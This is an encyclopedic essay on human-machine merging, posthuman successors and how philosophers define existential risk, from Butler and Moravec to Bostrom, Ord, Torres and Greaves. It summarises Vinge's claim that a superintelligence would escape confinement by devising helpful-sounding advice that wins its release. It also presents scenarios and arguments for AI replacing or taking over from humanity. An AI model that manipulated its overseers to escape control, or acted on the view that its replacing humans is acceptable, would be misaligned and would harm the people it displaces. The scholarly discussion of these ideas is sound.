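# Human-machine merging and posthuman successors in debates about existential risk

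## What the terms mean and how the idea of machine heirs began

Human-machine merging means joining human minds or bodies with machines so closely that they act as one system. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, or that humans made, and whose capacities go far beyond those of any person now alive. Both ideas come up often in discussions of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, but writers disagree about how they bear on that risk. Some count a posthuman future among the things a catastrophe would destroy. Others recommend merging as protection against artificial intelligence (AI), warn that posthumans would be the catastrophe, or hold that humanity could accept its own replacement. The disagreement is older than computers. The English writer Samuel Butler argued two sides of it in a New Zealand newspaper in the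 1860s.

### Posthumans, transhumanists and posthumanists

EBSCO's reference article *Posthuman* treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition as widely accepted. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) called a being posthuman if it has at least one "posthuman capacity", meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. He listed three general central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, and special faculties such as the appreciation of music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people.

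One such capacity is enough, so a woman of ordinary intelligence and feelings who was still in full health at 170 would qualify. Bostrom also set no condition on what the being is made of, so both a person with edited genes and a mind running on a computer could meet the definition. An argument that is persuasive about the healthy 170-year-old may not be persuasive about the mind on a computer.

Bostrom argued that some possible posthuman lives, though not necessarily all, would be very good, and that it could be very good for most present humans to become posthuman. He sorted the objections into levels: that it can't be done, that it would be too costly or dangerous, that it would harm society, that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, and that humans could not benefit from the change even if posthuman lives were good. His paper answers only the last two. It sets aside feasibility,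 risk and social consequences, which make up most of the debate about existential risk.

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Bostrom's *In defense of posthuman dignity* (2005) describes it as a position on human enhancement, the use of technology to raise abilities above the healthy norm. In his account, transhumanists want enhancements to be widely available, individuals to have broad discretion over which to use, and parents normally to have the right to choose them for future children. He calls their opponents, who generally reject the use of technology to modify human nature, bioconservatives. Sorgner's *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* goes beyond permission and names the desirability of becoming posthuman as a key premise. A person can think others should be free to become posthuman without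 thinking it good that they do, and much of the dispute over transhumanism depends on which claim is being discussed. Bostrom uses "transhuman" for a moderately enhanced, transitional being, whereas a transhumanist is anyone who accepts the view, enhanced or not.

Critical posthumanism is a school in the humanities that questions the idea of a fixed, separate and superior "human". It is not a programme for building posthumans. Herbrechter, in *Critical Posthumanism, Now*, describes a movement that removes humans from the centre of its picture of the world and rereads the humanist tradition rather than simply discarding it. He says its participants do not agree on what "the posthuman" means, or even on whether the "post" applies to the human or to humanism. He wants the school, among other tasks, to resist the technological determinism he finds rampant among transhumanists. Bostrom noted that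 the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, an early figure in the movement, used "posthuman" for a completely different concept.

Posthumans might arise through brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a computer, or through whole brain emulation, also called uploading, which would run a detailed copy of a brain as software. The copy could have a mind only if minds can run on any suitable physical system, a claim called substrate independence. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. A successor is a being, biological or digital, that replaces humanity as the dominant intelligence. Posthumans need not be successors, since a few thousand very long-lived people might leave everyone else's position largely unchanged.

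### Four uses of the same future

Some people treat a posthuman future as a good to protect, and they base this on the word "potential" in the definition of existential risk. If that potential includes lives far better than present ones, a disaster that rules them out is a loss even when humans survive it. Bostrom's formal definition refers only to potential, but his 2002 classification of existential risks mentions posthumanity explicitly. Others treat merging as a remedy for the danger from AI. An EBSCO article reports that some theorists think humans may have to merge with machines to escape subjugation or extinction by them. Posthumans can also be seen as a threat. The same article cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that enhancement, available at first only to the rich, could produce a superhuman group that controls or vanquishes everyone else. Finally, some writers consider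 posthuman or machine successors an acceptable replacement for humanity, a position now called successionism.

The communication scholar Robert Entman's account of framing offers a way to compare such uses. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text. A frame can define a problem, diagnose a cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American news, which presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not contain all four elements, and what it omits can matter as much as what it includes.

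Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that this affects judgement. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the safe option would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome, 22 percent did.

Suppose a woman of fifty begins a treatment in which technicians replace her neurons with electronic parts that accept the same inputs and give the same outputs. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so finishing in twenty years means replacing roughly 12 million a day. She goes on working and arguing with her sister, and at seventy she has no biological neurons left. The treatment then spreads until every living person has an electronic brain.

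The roboticist Hans Moravec described a much faster version in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and Leithauser (1989) quoted the description at length in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*. While the patient is awake, a robot surgeon builds a computer simulation of one thin layer of her brain tissue. She presses and releases a button that lets the simulation take over from the tissue, until she is satisfied that she feels no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the cells that are no longer needed and starts on the next layer, continuing until the skull is empty.

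Here is the twenty-year version, extended to everyone, under each of the four uses.

| Use | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good to protect | Humanity may never reach this stage | Extinction, collapse or a permanent halt to progress | The new population is part of what makes the future valuable | Prevent catastrophe and keep the option open |
| Remedy | Unaided humans cannot keep up with AI | Machines improve faster than brains do | The treatment is worth its costs if it keeps humans in control | Develop it quickly and offer it widely |
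| Threat | Early patients gain power over the rest, or the process destroys the people it claims to preserve | Unequal access, and competition that makes refusal ruinous | A grave wrong, perhaps extinction by instalments | Restrict the treatment or ban it |
| Acceptable replacement | Attachment to biology holds back better minds | Loyalty to the species or its DNA | Nothing of value ended with the last neuron | Let the change proceed and pass on what is worth keeping |

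Every row describes the same surgery, but the comparison differs. Someone who sees the electronic population as a good to protect compares it with a dead planet, while someone who proposes it as a remedy compares it with ordinary humans facing a superior AI. Those who see it as a threat compare it with the people who exist now. A defender of replacement compares the two kinds of mind and gives no weight to which came first.

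The number of patients matters too. For the one woman, the questions are whether she consented and survived, and her treatment hardly changes humanity's prospects. It does nothing to defend against AI, because that would require treating many people. Once everyone has the treatment, consent becomes doubtful, because the last person to refuse must earn a living among minds that have long surpassed hers. An undetected mistake also becomes final. Moravec's button offers less protection against such a mistake than it seems to, because if the simulation sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, the patient will report no difference even if she has lost part of her experience.

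The parallel with Kahneman and Tversky is limited. Their two wordings described the same outcome, so no fact could favour either. The four uses of the posthuman future, however, rest on different factual claims: that the woman survives, that electronic brains would keep pace with AI, that the first recipients would share their advantage. Some of these claims contradict others, and evidence could in principle count against a whole row of the table.

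### Butler, Bernal and Huxley

Butler published his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" under the name Cellarius in the *Press* of Christchurch on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. The letter, collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever as animals had developed from simpler forms. In place of natural selection, people bred the machines that were most useful to them, and they kept adding the self-regulating power that would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". Butler thought machines were advancing far faster than any animal. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors and would become to them what the horse and the dog are to man.

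Butler expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. But he conceded that machines might develop reproductive organs of their own, since people had an interest in making that happen, which would remove the machines' reason to be kind. He closes the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. The letter is satirical throughout, and it is hard to say how much of it he meant.

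Two years later Butler took the other side. "Lucubratio Ebria", which the *Press* printed on 29 July 1865, argues that machines are extra limbs, and that it was a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper" (Butler himself) in treating them as separate creatures. Butler counted an umbrella, a watch and a pocket-book as organs of the person who carried them, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people could own at once. The essay is an early statement of the idea of merging, and it also contains an objection to it. If tools are limbs, the rich have more limbs than the poor, and Butler suggested that the main varieties of the human race were now to be found among the rich and the poor.

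In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the Cambridge scientist J. D. Bernal imagined machinery becoming part of the body. He argued that a civilised worker's limbs take nine-tenths of the energy from food and do little for the mind. He described a physiologist with a broken neck who must give up either his body or his life, and who chooses to live on as a brain in a cylinder, with artificial circulation and with nerves wired to instruments. In time this could become the normal second half of life, after sixty to a hundred and twenty years of dancing, poetry and love-making in the flesh. Brains wired to machines could also be wired to one another, and a compound mind could outlive its members by replacing them as they died. Even the brain cells could be replaced, since he thought synthetic substitutes would not break the continuity of consciousness. Finally, a new life, keeping "none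 of the substance and all of the spirit of the old", takes humanity's place. A New Zealand newspaper notice of the time, *The Man of the Future*, called the book a "briskly dogmatic and provocative essay".

Bernal gave a future of roughly this kind an even chance. He thought that scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might change while the rest stayed as they were. He saw two forces against such a split, science's need for recruits from the whole population and scientists' sense of being part of humanity, but he expected both to weaken. The altered group might then be "obliged in self-defense to reduce the numbers of the others", or it might leave for space and keep the Earth as a human zoo, so well managed that the inhabitants never noticed. He described these outcomes with little sign of alarm. He also held that the dangers to humanity and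 its successors would not shrink as they grew wiser, because greater knowledge would lead them to take greater risks.

Later enthusiasts adopted the word "transhumanism" from the biologist Julian Huxley, who had much milder methods in mind. In *Transhumanism*, an essay of 1957, he proposed it as the name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". He defined it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". This was to happen through education, a better social environment and techniques of spiritual development, and the essay does not mention implants or thinking machines. Huxley wanted the whole species to take part, whereas Bernal foresaw it dividing. Huxley also predicted an existence as different from the present one as the present is from that of Peking man, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with "man remaining man". He had supported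 eugenics for decades, and he wrote in the essay that society must aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity" and called for a concerted policy against population growth.

### Moravec's mind children

Moravec directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University when he published *Mind Children*. He predicted a "postbiological" world in which machines have displaced the human race, and he called those machines humanity's progeny. His argument has four premises, which later writers have used both separately and together.

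1. Humans inherit through two channels, genes and culture. Culture lives in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and it grows much faster than the genes change.
2. Machines will eventually match every essential human function, and will maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture will then no longer need biological humans to carry it.
3. A person is a pattern, which can pass from a brain to a computer without loss. Moravec called this the pattern-identity position.
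4. What makes a being someone's descendant is what it has received from them in knowledge, skills and values. DNA is optional.

Leithauser reports Moravec's estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys had risen a trillionfold since the start of the twentieth century, and that the largest supercomputers of the late 1980s matched the one-gram brain of a mouse. Moravec expected machines as complex as humans within the next century. In his later book *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted that machines would reach human level in 2040 and overtake humans in 2050.

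The premises about culture and self-sufficient machines support a forecast that genes will lose an evolutionary race, but they give no reason to welcome that outcome. The reasons come from the other two premises. If persons are patterns, individuals can move into the new world themselves, and if descent runs through knowledge and values, those who stay behind will at least have left heirs. The case for welcoming the outcome therefore depends heavily on the machines actually having those values. In *Robot*, Moravec predicted that they will "share our goals and values", but his own account of evolution gives grounds for doubting this. In his short essay *After Life*, the descendants design still smarter progeny at a greatly accelerated pace, and each new generation could lose the inherited values. Competition among machines would favour whatever spreads, which might or might not include human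 values.

Leithauser found the book invigorating but criticized it on a different point. Moravec, he wrote, assumes that other machinery can duplicate a mind, and so skips the field's central controversy. In an early chapter, Moravec puts "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks when he applies them to a robot's control signals. He then drops the marks, as though the words meant the same for robots as for people. Leithauser also doubted that an immortal being would still be human. He suggested that each individual might live forever while the species, whose hopes had formed around a short life, disappeared.

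The image of AI as humanity's child is still in use. The economist Robin Hanson used it in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) to argue that hostility to AI makes no more evolutionary sense than hostility to descendants who will some day live in space. Spinney's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host congratulated guests from the AI industry on being the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. Opponents quote Moravec as well as admirers. The New Atlantis essay *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, whose subtitle refers to a project to make human beings extinct, opens with his sentence about a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny."

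### Vinge and the amplified human

Moravec pictured humans as parents who step aside, but the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether humans themselves could change. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible sources: computers, large networks together with their users, intimate links between person and computer, and biological improvement of the brain. He took the idea of runaway improvement from the mathematician I. J. Good. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so each generation could build a better one, and do so sooner. Vinge called the resulting break in history the Singularity.

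He then argued that nobody could prevent or contain it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. Physical confinement would fail because the machine would think much faster than its captors. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In one minute of the masters' time, the prisoners would have almost two years to devise helpful-sounding advice that would set them free. Built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

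To influence the starting conditions, Vinge proposed more work on what he called intelligence amplification, which meant making people smarter through tools, networks and interfaces. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, better software for group work, and direct links to nerves. He thought amplification should be easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems and engineers need only add to the result. The record since then does not support this for implants, since AI software has advanced far faster than devices in the brain. It looks better for the looser partnerships on his list, in which a person works with a capable program through a screen.

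Later advocates of merging often reuse this reasoning: superhuman intelligence is coming, competition rules out a ban, confinement will fail, and so people had better become part of it. Vinge did not call amplification safe. He wrote that he had hoped the discussion would produce some clearly safer approaches, but that he could be sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give humanity more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also worried that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might turn out gentler than an amplified human one.

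In the best outcome he could describe, humans would become their own successors, remember where they came from in ways that tempered whatever injustice followed, and treat kindly those who chose not to change. Even this troubled him. He argued that a mind that stays the same size cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop more than a person. It has to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the enlarged mind could have for the one it started from.

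## How a posthuman future entered the definition of existential risk

Vinge hoped that humans would become their own successors, but he had no term for a future in which they never did. Bostrom supplied one nine years later in *Existential Risks* (2002), which called a risk existential if a bad outcome would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

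Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. A terminal risk doesn't have to kill anyone. His examples for a single person include a lifetime prison sentence, which leaves the prisoner alive but takes away most of the chance to live the sort of life he or she aspires to. An existential disaster could leave everyone in that position.

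The definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than Homo sapiens, so it covers present humans and any intelligent beings that later descend from them or that they create. It also refers to "potential," which means little until someone specifies what the potential is for, as Bostrom did in his classification.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, only bangs are defined without mentioning posthumans. A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. His examples include self-replicating nanobots, nuclear war, engineered viruses and a badly programmed superintelligence.

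In a crunch, human life continues but humankind's potential "to develop into posthumanity is permanently thwarted". Posthumanity here means a whole society of posthumans. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but covers only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but evolves gradually and irrevocably away from nearly everything people value.

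Bostrom made this standard of success even clearer when he discussed probability. He suggested estimating the "chances of creating a posthuman world" by adding up the probabilities of the various disasters and subtracting the total from one. This calculation assumes that humanity will either become posthuman in a good way or suffer an existential disaster.

Bostrom did not think every posthuman world would be acceptable. In his main example of a shriek, someone uploads a mind before anyone has built human-level AI. The upload then goes through the runaway improvement that Vinge expected of machines, until it has superhuman intelligence while everyone else is roughly as before. If that individual is selfish and stops others from uploading, the posthuman world will reflect one egoist's preferences. In his main example of a whimper, replicators compete to colonise space. The winners are those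 that use all their resources to send out more probes, so whatever else people cared about gradually disappears. Bostrom took this danger seriously even though it is slow, because choices made soon might set civilisation on a course it could not change.

Bostrom treated even delay as a possible catastrophe. Many people alive when he wrote the paper did not want to die and wanted the chance to become posthuman. If a desirable future must include as many of them as possible, a smooth transition completed in 2082, eighty years after the paper, would come too late for nearly all of them and would count as a shriek. Bostrom said that this condition involved a deep problem about value, which he did not try to resolve.

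### Why a contented human world can count as a catastrophe

Bostrom cited *Brave New World*, the novel by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous, as an example of a crunch brought about by government. Most people in the novel are content, but the state has bred, conditioned and drugged them, so readers have reasons to dislike their society besides its being a crunch. To set those reasons aside, suppose that five billion healthy people live at peace for a billion years, with good schools and clean rivers, under institutions that make enhancement impossible forever. This would still be a crunch by Bostrom's definition, even if everyone were happy and had consented to it.

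A comparison with the past makes the verdict somewhat plausible. Suppose a world government had permanently stopped medicine from advancing in 1700, when something like half of all children died before adulthood. People would still have fallen in love and made music, and most would never have known what they were missing. It still seems right to call that a disaster. If posthuman lives would be as much better than present lives as present lives are than those of 1700, permanently halting changes to human biology today would be the same kind of loss.

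That argument depends on Bostrom's separate case that posthuman lives could be very good. It also leaves out that parents in 1700 badly wanted their children to live, so the freeze would have frustrated a wish they already had, while the contented billions have no such wish. Anyone who judges a life by the standards of the person living it will find much less wrong with their world.

The word "permanently" limits the claim. A population that declines enhancement in every generation, but leaves the next one free to choose differently, has not thwarted its potential. Bostrom's list of crunches is less careful on this point, because it includes "technological arrest", in which the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult and humanity never manages it. If the transition is impossible, it is hard to see what potential anyone lost.

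Bostrom judged crunches much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them dominate strategy. But because he classified them as existential disasters, they count as failures under Maxipok, his rule of thumb in the same paper. The rule is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. A policy that made extinction less likely by permanently closing off the posthuman future would gain nothing under this rule, since it would replace one existential disaster with another.

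### From posthumanity to technological maturity

Bostrom revised the scheme in a working paper, *The concept of existential risk* (2011), and published the revision in 2013 as *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The new definition covered risks that threatened to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its "potential for desirable future development". Specifying premature extinction was sensible because the universe will not support life forever. The word "desirable" also put a value judgement into the definition that had previously been visible only in the classes of risk.

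The new classes measure success by technological maturity, Bostrom's term for having close to the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Crunch |
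| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches it, but in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Shriek |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them permanently | Whimper |

Crunches depended on what people had failed to become, whereas stagnation depends on what they are unable to do. A civilisation with mature technology whose members preferred to stay ordinary humans would not have stagnated. To call it a catastrophe, a critic would have to show that its way of life was dismally flawed, which is debatable. The world of five billion people in the earlier example would still count as a failure if its institutions held technology in general at a modest level, because Bostrom would class it as a plateau, one of the forms of stagnation.

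The theory still had a place for posthumans. In a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Bostrom explained that he defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life because he saw no reason to suppose that the biological idea of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". People might alter themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with present humans, and this need not be a catastrophe in any sense. He added in the 2013 paper that permanently ruling out such a change might itself be a catastrophe.

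The 2013 paper also describes a technologically successful future that is worthless. Machines built without consciousness replace biological minds, so nobody is there to enjoy the enormous economy. This is a flawed realisation, and it shows that Bostrom did not equate value with capability.

### Ord's moral agents

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord used a much shorter definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and defined an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Greaves noted in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that Ord did not need to mention extinction, because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

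Ord also used "humanity" broadly, to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans might give rise to. He wrote that humans matter to his definition of existential risk because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons and argument. If they fail, he argued, the capacity to push the world towards what is best or just disappears with them.

Greaves regards Ord's definition and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent. They give the same result for nearly all the disasters people worry about, but Ord's explanation sets a condition that successors must meet to count as humanity, and Bostrom's wording does not. A machine that was brilliant at achieving its goals but unresponsive to moral argument would still be intelligence originating on Earth, as in Bostrom's wording, but would not be humanity as Ord uses the word.

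Ord also shared Bostrom's concern about humanity never changing, and wrote towards the end of the book that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander most of its potential.

Convergence Analysis tried an explicitly broader definition, in which an existential catastrophe destroys the long-term potential of humanity "or its descendants" to bring about morally valuable outcomes. The post also considered leaving out humanity and referring to the potential for value in the universe. Under that version, human extinction would not have destroyed the universe's potential if another intelligent species, either evolving later on Earth or already living elsewhere, went on to do great things. The post therefore favoured keeping Ord's wording, even though this means an existential catastrophe could in theory turn out not to be very bad.

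### How much of the value depends on emulated minds

Bostrom's 2013 paper estimates how much future life an existential catastrophe could prevent. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it can support 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. If biological humans spread through the reachable universe, they could live at least 10³⁴ years in total. If future minds run mainly on computers, the lower bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years, as experienced by the emulated minds.

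| Who lives in the future | Years of life | Lives of 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans across reachable space | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
| Emulated minds across reachable space | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² |

The case for preventing extinction holds even without counting the emulated minds. With 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth, lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves a hundred million lives in expectation. Someone who dismisses uploading can therefore use the same calculation to argue for asteroid surveys or smaller nuclear arsenals.

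The claim that a purely human future would waste nearly all of humanity's potential depends on counting emulated minds. If ordinary humans settled every galaxy they could reach and lived there happily for as long as physics allows, but never uploaded a mind, they would realise one part in 10²⁰ of what was possible, by Bostrom's figures. On a scale from extinction at zero to the emulated future at one, their civilisation would be practically indistinguishable from extinction.

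Emulated minds account for nearly all of the expected total even if uploading probably won't work. If the emulated future has only a 1 percent chance of being possible, it still contributes 10⁵² years, against 10³⁴ for biological humans across space, who therefore account for about one part in 10¹⁸. The two contributions become equal only when the chance falls to 10⁻²⁰, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that certain about the nature of consciousness. One response is to accept that nearly all the expected value of the future lies in emulated minds. Another is to distrust a method that lets a possibility with one chance in a billion billion outweigh everything else. Philosophers call decision rules with this feature fanatical, and they have not agreed on how to avoid them.

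The whole gap between 10³⁴ and 10⁵⁴ depends on substrate independence and on the assumption that a year as software is worth as much as a year in a body. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a successful upload would preserve the original mind's consciousness, but this leaves open whether anyone can achieve one. If software cannot be conscious, a spacefaring civilisation that uploaded everyone because of these numbers would lose up to 10³⁴ years of experience and gain none.

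Space settlement accounts for the rise from 10¹⁸ to 10³⁴. The largest estimate, which counts emulated minds, also depends on space settlement, because computers confined to Earth would have only a small share of the energy and matter that estimate requires.

The calculation also assumes the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On this view, a good life that never begins is a loss, even though nobody exists to suffer it. Greaves notes that the total view naturally implies that early extinction would be enormously bad. The implications of person-affecting views, which hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, are less clear. Views that give strong priority to preventing suffering are less likely to imply that early extinction would be bad at all.

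A person can reject the total view and still think extinction would be terrible. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's description of people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would mourn the discoveries that extinction prevented, but multiplying the number of future minds by 10²⁰ would not make the loss 10²⁰ times as great for them.

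All three figures are for lives that could exist, but an expected value must also account for the chance that humanity dies out first. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity could expect to last about a hundred more centuries. A billion people on Earth for that long comes to 10¹¹ lives, a hundred thousand times fewer than Bostrom's smallest estimate. The huge totals add much to the expected value only if there is a real chance that the risk will fall close to zero and stay there. Some people expect mature technology to make humanity that safe, but this is a separate assumption that doesn't follow from the estimates.

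### Good extinction and bad extinction

Many people explain existential risk more simply, as a threat to the existence of the human species. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, found a version of this definition on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and tested it with a thought experiment. Torres imagined that over millions of years, natural selection turns humans into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, which is wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic. The new species learns how to build devices that could destroy the universe, and how to ensure that nobody ever uses them to do so. Homo sapiens no longer exists, so by the simple definition an existential catastrophe has occurred, although nothing bad has happened to anyone. Torres called this the Problem of Good Extinction.

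Bostrom's definition gives a sensible answer here, because intelligent life from Earth is doing better than ever. Torres then constructed the opposite case. Researchers upload the mind of a religious extremist, and the upload thinks far faster than any brain. It copies itself into a large population, and the copies improve themselves until the gap in intelligence between them and humans is like that between humans and guinea pigs. Every copy keeps the extremist's beliefs. Greater intelligence does not correct them, since on Bostrom's own "orthogonality thesis" almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The copies destroy humanity, then develop every kind of technology, colonise the cosmos and live happily.

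In this story, everyone now alive is dead, but Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and fulfilled much of its potential. Under a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, no existential catastrophe took place. Torres called this the Problem of Bad Extinction, and pointed out that Bostrom himself would certainly count such an outcome as a catastrophe and had written at length about preventing it.

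How serious a problem the case poses for the definition depends on what the extremists' future is like. If they survive but their world is cruel or empty, the word "desirable" in the 2013 definition covers it. The 2002 classification also had a place for it among the shrieks, near the egoistical upload. The case is harder to answer if the killers flourish. A defender of Bostrom can reply that killing eight billion people would be the worst crime in history, but that "existential catastrophe" is a technical term for the loss of future value and need not cover every atrocity. That reply is consistent, but it means someone could spend a career preventing existential catastrophes, so defined, without being committed to preventing these killings. Some later arguments for replacing humanity with AI rely on the same gap in the definition, though the successors they describe are kinder.

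Torres also objected that no fact settles what counts as potential. An anarcho-primitivist might hold that life reaches its full potential when people go back to hunting and gathering. For that person, permanent high technology would count as the crunch. Critics have since argued more broadly that these definitions reflect a transhumanist ideology.

To repair the definition, Torres tentatively suggested specifying who would suffer the catastrophe. An existential risk would then be a risk of a terminal, worldwide and lasting catastrophe for the present population or for any future population "that we care about". This gives the intuitive answer in both cases, since people can care about *Gedanken experimentus* and object to the extremist's copies. The contented human world also no longer counts as a catastrophe, at least for anyone who cares about its inhabitants, because nothing has killed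 them or made their lives worse.

The definition's weak point is the word "we", since the extremist's fellow believers might care very much about the copies. Two people could agree on the definition and on every fact about a future, and still disagree about whether it included an existential catastrophe.

### Naming what must survive

Another way to repair the definition is to name a quality that the survivors must have. Finneron-Burns shows why belonging to the species is not enough. In one of her cases, a disaster leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason but leaves their bodies unharmed. She also considers a world in which everyone's life is wretched, and one, borrowed from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation begins without knowing that an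 earlier one existed. Homo sapiens survives in all four cases, but many people would still say that humanity had not survived, or at least that what they wanted to save was gone.

These cases suggest identifying humanity with human abilities, achievements and flourishing. Finneron-Burns recognises the problem that humanity could then continue without any humans. A definition broadened to explain why bare survival isn't enough also covers machine successors. Someone who wants human beings in particular to survive needs a reason other than what humans can do, because machines might one day do the same things.

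Greaves considered defining existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent and sentient life. Because this definition requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, Bostrom's wealthy world of unconscious machines would not count as survival. She accepts that, judged impartially, enhanced posthumans or AI could replace Homo sapiens without catastrophe if they had the qualities that make humans special. But she gives a counterexample to the sentience requirement in a footnote. An AI with no experiences of its own might take over, let humanity die out, and then create vast numbers of other beings with excellent lives. Greaves says this need not be an existential catastrophe. If she is right, requiring humanity's successors to be sentient was a proxy for requiring that many good lives exist, whoever lives them.

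Extinction is in any case too narrow for her purpose, because a permanent dictatorship could be about as bad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had also used dictatorship to criticise Bostrom's definition. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If this counts as an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss was not permanent. If it doesn't count, the term leaves out the kind of event people want to prevent. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the regime's arrival is one catastrophe, and if the last hope of escape later disappears, that is another.

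Greaves reaches a similar position by asking what "potential" could mean. If it is the best future that remains possible, a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of escape has hardly reduced it. If it is what humanity would achieve by acting as well as possible, many feared dictatorships drop out, because the fear is precisely that people will not act that way. She concludes that a workable notion of potential amounts to expected value. On her preferred definition, an existential catastrophe brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Leaving the condition of permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

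E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

Here V is value, X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90 percent for α but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable.

The formula can be applied to a treaty that bans posthumans forever. Suppose a good posthuman future is worth 100 units and has a probability of 30 percent, a lasting human future is worth 10 units and has a probability of 50 percent, and extinction is worth nothing and has the remaining 20 percent. The expected value is 35. If the treaty shifts the posthuman future's 30 percent to the human future, the expected value falls to 8, a loss of 77 percent. That is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50 percent loss, but not if it is 90 percent. Even if the treaty also removed all risk of extinction, the loss would be 71 percent. But if the posthuman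 future is worth only 20 units, the original treaty lowers the expected value by 27 percent, which is not a catastrophe under either threshold. If the posthuman future is instead worth 10²⁰ times as much as the human one, which is Bostrom's ratio of emulated to biological life, the treaty would eliminate almost all of the expected value.

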